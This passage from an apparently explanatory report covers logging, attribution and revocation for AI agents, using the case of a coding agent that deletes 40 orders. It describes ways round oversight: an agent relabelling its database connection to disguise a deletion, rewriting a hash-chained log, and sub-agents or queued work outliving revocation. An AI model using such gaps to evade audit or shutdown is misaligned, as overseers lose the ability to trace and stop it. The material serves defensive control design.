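Suppose that, despite this testing, 40 orders disappear one Tuesday morning and three of them turn out to be genuine. The company has to find out what deleted them and who instructed it to, and stop the agent before it deletes more.

### What to record

A useful log record identifies the user, the agent and the session. It gives the exact operation, the rule the proxy applied, the person who approved the operation, and the result. If Dana's coding agent deleted the orders after she approved the request on her phone, the record might look like this:

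```json
{
  "sequence": 48213,
  "request": "r-7c19",
  "time": "2026-10-06T09:14:07Z",
  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "coding-agent",
  "instance": 4,
  "session": "s-5521",
  "instruction": "m-208",
  "operation": "delete_orders",
  "orders": "9101-9140",
  "rule": "coding_agent_bulk_delete",
  "rule_version": 3,
  "decision": "held, then released",
  "approver": "dana",
  "result": "40 rows deleted"
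}
```

The "instruction" field points to the message in which Dana asked for the work. The rule's version matters because someone may have changed the rule since. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control system for agents, now in private pilots, in which customers can similarly redefine actions. An action's name in an old record therefore doesn't show what it meant at the time, so each record refers to the definition then in force. Racioppi's design also records the result of checking the call against each condition of the rule. Here, that would show that 40 rows exceeded the limit of ten.

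The log needs separate fields for the decision and the result because the database may fail to carry out a command that the proxy allowed. If the connection drops before the database replies, the result should be "unknown", since the command may or may not have deleted the orders. The proxy should also log refusals, because a run of refused exports may be the first sign that an agent is following a stranger's instructions.

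### Matching the proxy's log to the database's

If agents share a database account, the request number can connect the database's log to the proxy's. Besides adding it to a query as a comment, the proxy can often attach it to the connection as a label. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it would send this command just before the deletion:

```sql
SET application_name = 'r-7c19';
```

If the administrators include that label in the log's format, an investigator can search both logs for "r-7c19". Proxies often keep database connections open and reuse them for different agents, so the proxy has to set a new label before each command. It also has to stop the agent from changing the label, or the agent could make its deletion look like part of someone else's request.

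The company can also compare the two logs every day to find commands that bypassed the proxy or that the proxy failed to record. Racioppi plans to measure how completely the logs match while restarting the proxy and interrupting its decision service, and would treat any gap as a defect.

An agent's name can also differ between logs. The nightly agent may be "order-repair-agent" at the proxy, a SPIFFE address at the token service and a client number at the bug tracker. Oswal and Cadeddu keep a fixed mapping between these names so that an investigator can follow one identity across the logs. The tracker's log is harder to match, because its operator would have to record the request number and share the log.

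### A log that reveals tampering

Whoever caused the deletion may want to change the record of it. A hash-chained log makes such a change detectable. Kodathala's gateway calculates a fingerprint, or hash, for each record from the previous record's hash, the record's number and its contents:

```text
hash(n) = SHA-256(hash(n − 1), n, contents of record n)
```

Here is a chain of three records, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

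| Record | Previous hash | Contents | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | Coding agent reads order 9101 | 8f21 |
| 2 | 8f21 | Coding agent deletes 40 orders | c07a |
| 3 | c07a | Summarizer reads a bug report | 51be |

Now suppose an administrator changes "40" to "4" in record 2:

1. A checking program recalculates the hash of record 2 and gets 19d3. The stored hash is c07a, so the program reports a break.
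2. The administrator replaces the stored hash with 19d3. Record 3 still gives c07a as the previous hash, so the break moves there.
3. The administrator puts 19d3 into record 3 and recalculates its hash, then does the same for every later record. The chain is now consistent, and the program finds nothing wrong.

Someone who can rewrite the whole log can do all this quickly, because the calculation needs no secret. But the latest hash will no longer be 51be, so it won't match if the company has kept a copy of 51be where the administrator can't alter it. The copy also exposes someone who cuts off the newest records, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. Kodathala suggests keeping the copy in storage that blocks overwriting, or in a public log that accepts only additions. Racioppi suggests having an outside service timestamp the log at intervals. With hourly copies, an insider has up to an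 hour to alter the newest records undetected.

Signing each record helps against someone who can edit the log but can't use the signing key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both could rewrite the history and sign it again, and only an earlier export held by someone else would expose the change. They therefore let customers export records and check them with a separate program. An export should also state which period it covers and whether it is complete, since a selection of genuine records can leave out relevant ones.

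The checking program also needs to be tested. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of theirs verified nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready". Dana's company could alter a record in a copy of the log and see whether the program flags the change.

### Whether Dana intended it

Even if no one has altered the record, it proves only that some software presented a credential naming Dana and the coding agent. If that credential was a token bound to a key, the record also proves that the software could use the key. It doesn't prove that Dana wanted the orders deleted.

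Her approval is better evidence, because it applied to those 40 orders, though she may not have read the list. For the many actions that need no approval, the investigator has to rely on her instruction. South contrasts agents with ordinary software, where clicking a button is a clear and auditable sign of what someone wants. An agent may have to work out what the user has authorized from a scanned invoice with a spoken command, or from a long email thread. "Clean up yesterday's import" might or might not cover deleting orders. The company should keep the wording of instructions so that it can tell an agent that exceeded a clear request from one that guessed at a vague one.

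Linking an action to the right instruction can be difficult. In Kodathala's gateway, each tool call cites the latest verified message in the session. If Dana asked for the deletion and then wrote "thanks" while the agent was still working, the deletion would cite "thanks" instead of the request.

The gateway also issues a QR code for each message, as a receipt that people can forward and check later. The code covers the user, the message's identifier and a fingerprint of the message's content, but not the tool call. It can support the claim that Dana sent a message, but not that she meant the agent to delete order 9117. It therefore falls short of Kodathala's description of it as proof that a specific person authorized a specific action.

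### What to switch off

The company can cut off a person, an agent or a single session:

| What the company disables | What should stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's account | Dana and every agent acting for her | The nightly agent and her colleagues' agents |
| The coding agent | That agent, for every engineer who uses it | Dana's own work in the console |
| Session s-5521 | One run of the agent | Dana and her other agents |

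If the agent misread one instruction, ending the session is enough. If a new version of the agent has a fault, the company should disable the agent for everyone. It should disable Dana's account if she leaves or someone has stolen her login. When the cause is still unclear, disabling the agent for an hour does less harm than a second deletion. The company has these choices only if Dana, the agent and the session have separate credentials.

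### How long a token keeps working

These steps may not take effect immediately. A proxy can check a signed token without contacting the identity provider, so it may accept the token until the token expires. In Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, an access token can work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026).

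The number of commands that can still get through is the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. For an agent that sends two commands a second:

| When the proxy stops accepting the token | Longest delay | Further commands |
|---|---|---|
| At the next status check, every ten seconds | 10 seconds | 20 |
| When a ten-minute token expires | 600 seconds | 1,200 |
| When a 90-minute token expires | 5,400 seconds | 10,800 |

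These are upper limits, because part of the token's lifetime may have already passed when the administrator acts. The ten-second figure holds only if the status service responds promptly and has current information.

Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a "kill switch" on every request, so once the switch is on, the agent's next command fails. The check delays every command and adds load, and they warn that operators hesitate to use a slow switch. If 100 agents each send two commands a second, checking every command takes 200 lookups a second, while checking each agent every ten seconds takes 10 lookups a second. Dana's company could check before every deletion or payment and rely on the ten-second check for reads.

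### Signals that end a session early

The proxy can also react sooner if the identity provider sends it a message when something changes. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework defines how services exchange such messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, credentials and devices. One event, as Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) specify it in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, announces that a session is no longer valid. For Dana's agent, with short names in place of web addresses, the message might be:

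```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "orders-proxy",
  "jti": "e91c",
  "iat": 1791278460,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "complex",
    "user": {
      "format": "iss_sub",
      "iss": "company-login",
      "sub": "dana"
    },
    "session": { "format": "opaque", "id": "s-5521" }
  },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1791278458 }
  }
}
```

The proxy checks the message's signature, finds the session that matches both the user and the session number, and refuses further commands from that session. Without the session number, the message would apply to all of Dana's sessions.

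A company can't assume that its products handle the narrower message. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) sets out draft minimum requirements for products that exchange these signals. Products have to support only two ways of identifying who an event is about, an email address and an identifier from a named issuer. Two products could therefore meet the draft and still be unable to end one of Dana's sessions without ending them all.

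Support exists but is uneven. The framework and CAEP became final in September 2025, and the OpenID Foundation named Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. Its *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) reports that eight implementations, including ones from Google, Okta and SailPoint, exchanged signals successfully that October. The minimum requirements for interoperability are still unfinished, because the working group decided in September 2026 to revise them and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

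Different products support different parts of the system. SailPoint's *New Capability* describes a signal that goes out when a company marks an employee as "Terminated". The receiving products respond according to how the company has configured them. Google (2025) announced a closed beta in which its Workspace office software ends a user's session when it receives such a signal, and Google's integration guide still carried a beta label in April 2026.

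According to Microsoft, its Continuous Access Evaluation lets an application reject an unexpired token after events such as a disabled account, a changed password or an administrator's decision to revoke a token. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, added the mechanism in late 2025. Before that, Wong (2025) explains, access could last up to an hour after someone disabled an account. Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory*, written while the mechanism was in preview, repeats Microsoft's warning that signals can arrive up to 15 minutes late, which is enough time for 1,800 commands at two per second.

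Because signals can end a session, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours and says this doesn't weaken security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a signal never arrived and nothing else stopped the agent, a 28-hour token would allow up to 201,600 further commands. Dana's company should keep its agents' tokens short and treat signals as extra protection. This matters most for outside services such as the bug tracker, where the company can't add status checks.

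### Work that outlives the permission

Before the company ends session s-5521, the coding agent may have started a search agent that has its own token. Disabling "coding-agent" may not stop the search agent, because a proxy that follows the token standard applies its rules to the current actor, which is now the search agent. The company can give every sub-agent the parent's session number and have the proxy refuse requests from all of them when that session ends. Racioppi's design also prevents a sub-agent's permission from lasting longer than its parent's, which limits the damage if the proxy fails to block a sub-agent.

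A sub-agent that several people share needs different treatment. If Dana and a colleague share a search agent, ending her session shouldn't interrupt his work. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records each grant separately and keeps a shared agent running while at least one independent grant remains. The proxy would still have to refuse requests that depended on Dana's grant.

Queued work needs another check when it runs. Suppose the coding agent queued 300 apology emails at 9:10 and the company ended its session at 9:12. A mail program sends the emails under its own account, so they would still go out after the agent lost its permission. Each email should include the session number and the version of the permission that allowed it, and the mail program should check both just before sending.

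Zhou and Zhang point out that revocation blocks future reads but doesn't remove data the agent has stored, and nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. The company has to find those copies itself, though the log shows which orders the agent read.

If a refund request times out and the company then revokes the agent's permission, the agent can't retry, but the first request may have succeeded. The company should check with the payment service whether the refund went through before anyone issues it again. If every attempt at the refund uses the same identifier, a service that supports such identifiers can recognize duplicates. Zhou and Zhang warn that after a timeout, an agent may change the amount or split the payment, and the new request may then no longer carry the old identifier.

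### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough for this investigation also records Dana's working day, including what she asked for, when she was active, how often she made mistakes and how quickly she approved each request. It may also hold customers' data, because an agent that searches for a customer's address puts that address in the command.

The company can record less and still be able to trace a change. When an agent attempts an action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system doesn't recognize, the system adds the parameter names to a list of unknown actions. The list has no place for the values, since nobody has yet decided which are sensitive. Racioppi would replace sensitive values with hashes, so that the company can later prove what a value was without keeping it in the log. A plain hash does little to protect an order number or phone number, because anyone with the log can hash every possible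 number and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each number before hashing it prevents this.

Deleting personal data from old records can conflict with keeping the hash chain intact. Kodathala's gateway encrypts the contents of messages and commands, but its hashes cover fingerprints of the contents instead of the encrypted text. After a set period, the gateway clears the encrypted text and keeps the rest of the record, so the chain still passes its check. The remaining fingerprints could still reveal short, predictable contents, as Racioppi's hashes could.

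Dana's company could keep full records of deletions and payments for a year but the details of ordinary reads for only a month, and require a second person's approval to search the log by employee. It could also record every command her agents send but only the changes Dana makes when she works in the console herself, though only if the agents have their own identities. If they use her session, the company has to monitor her as closely as it monitors them.
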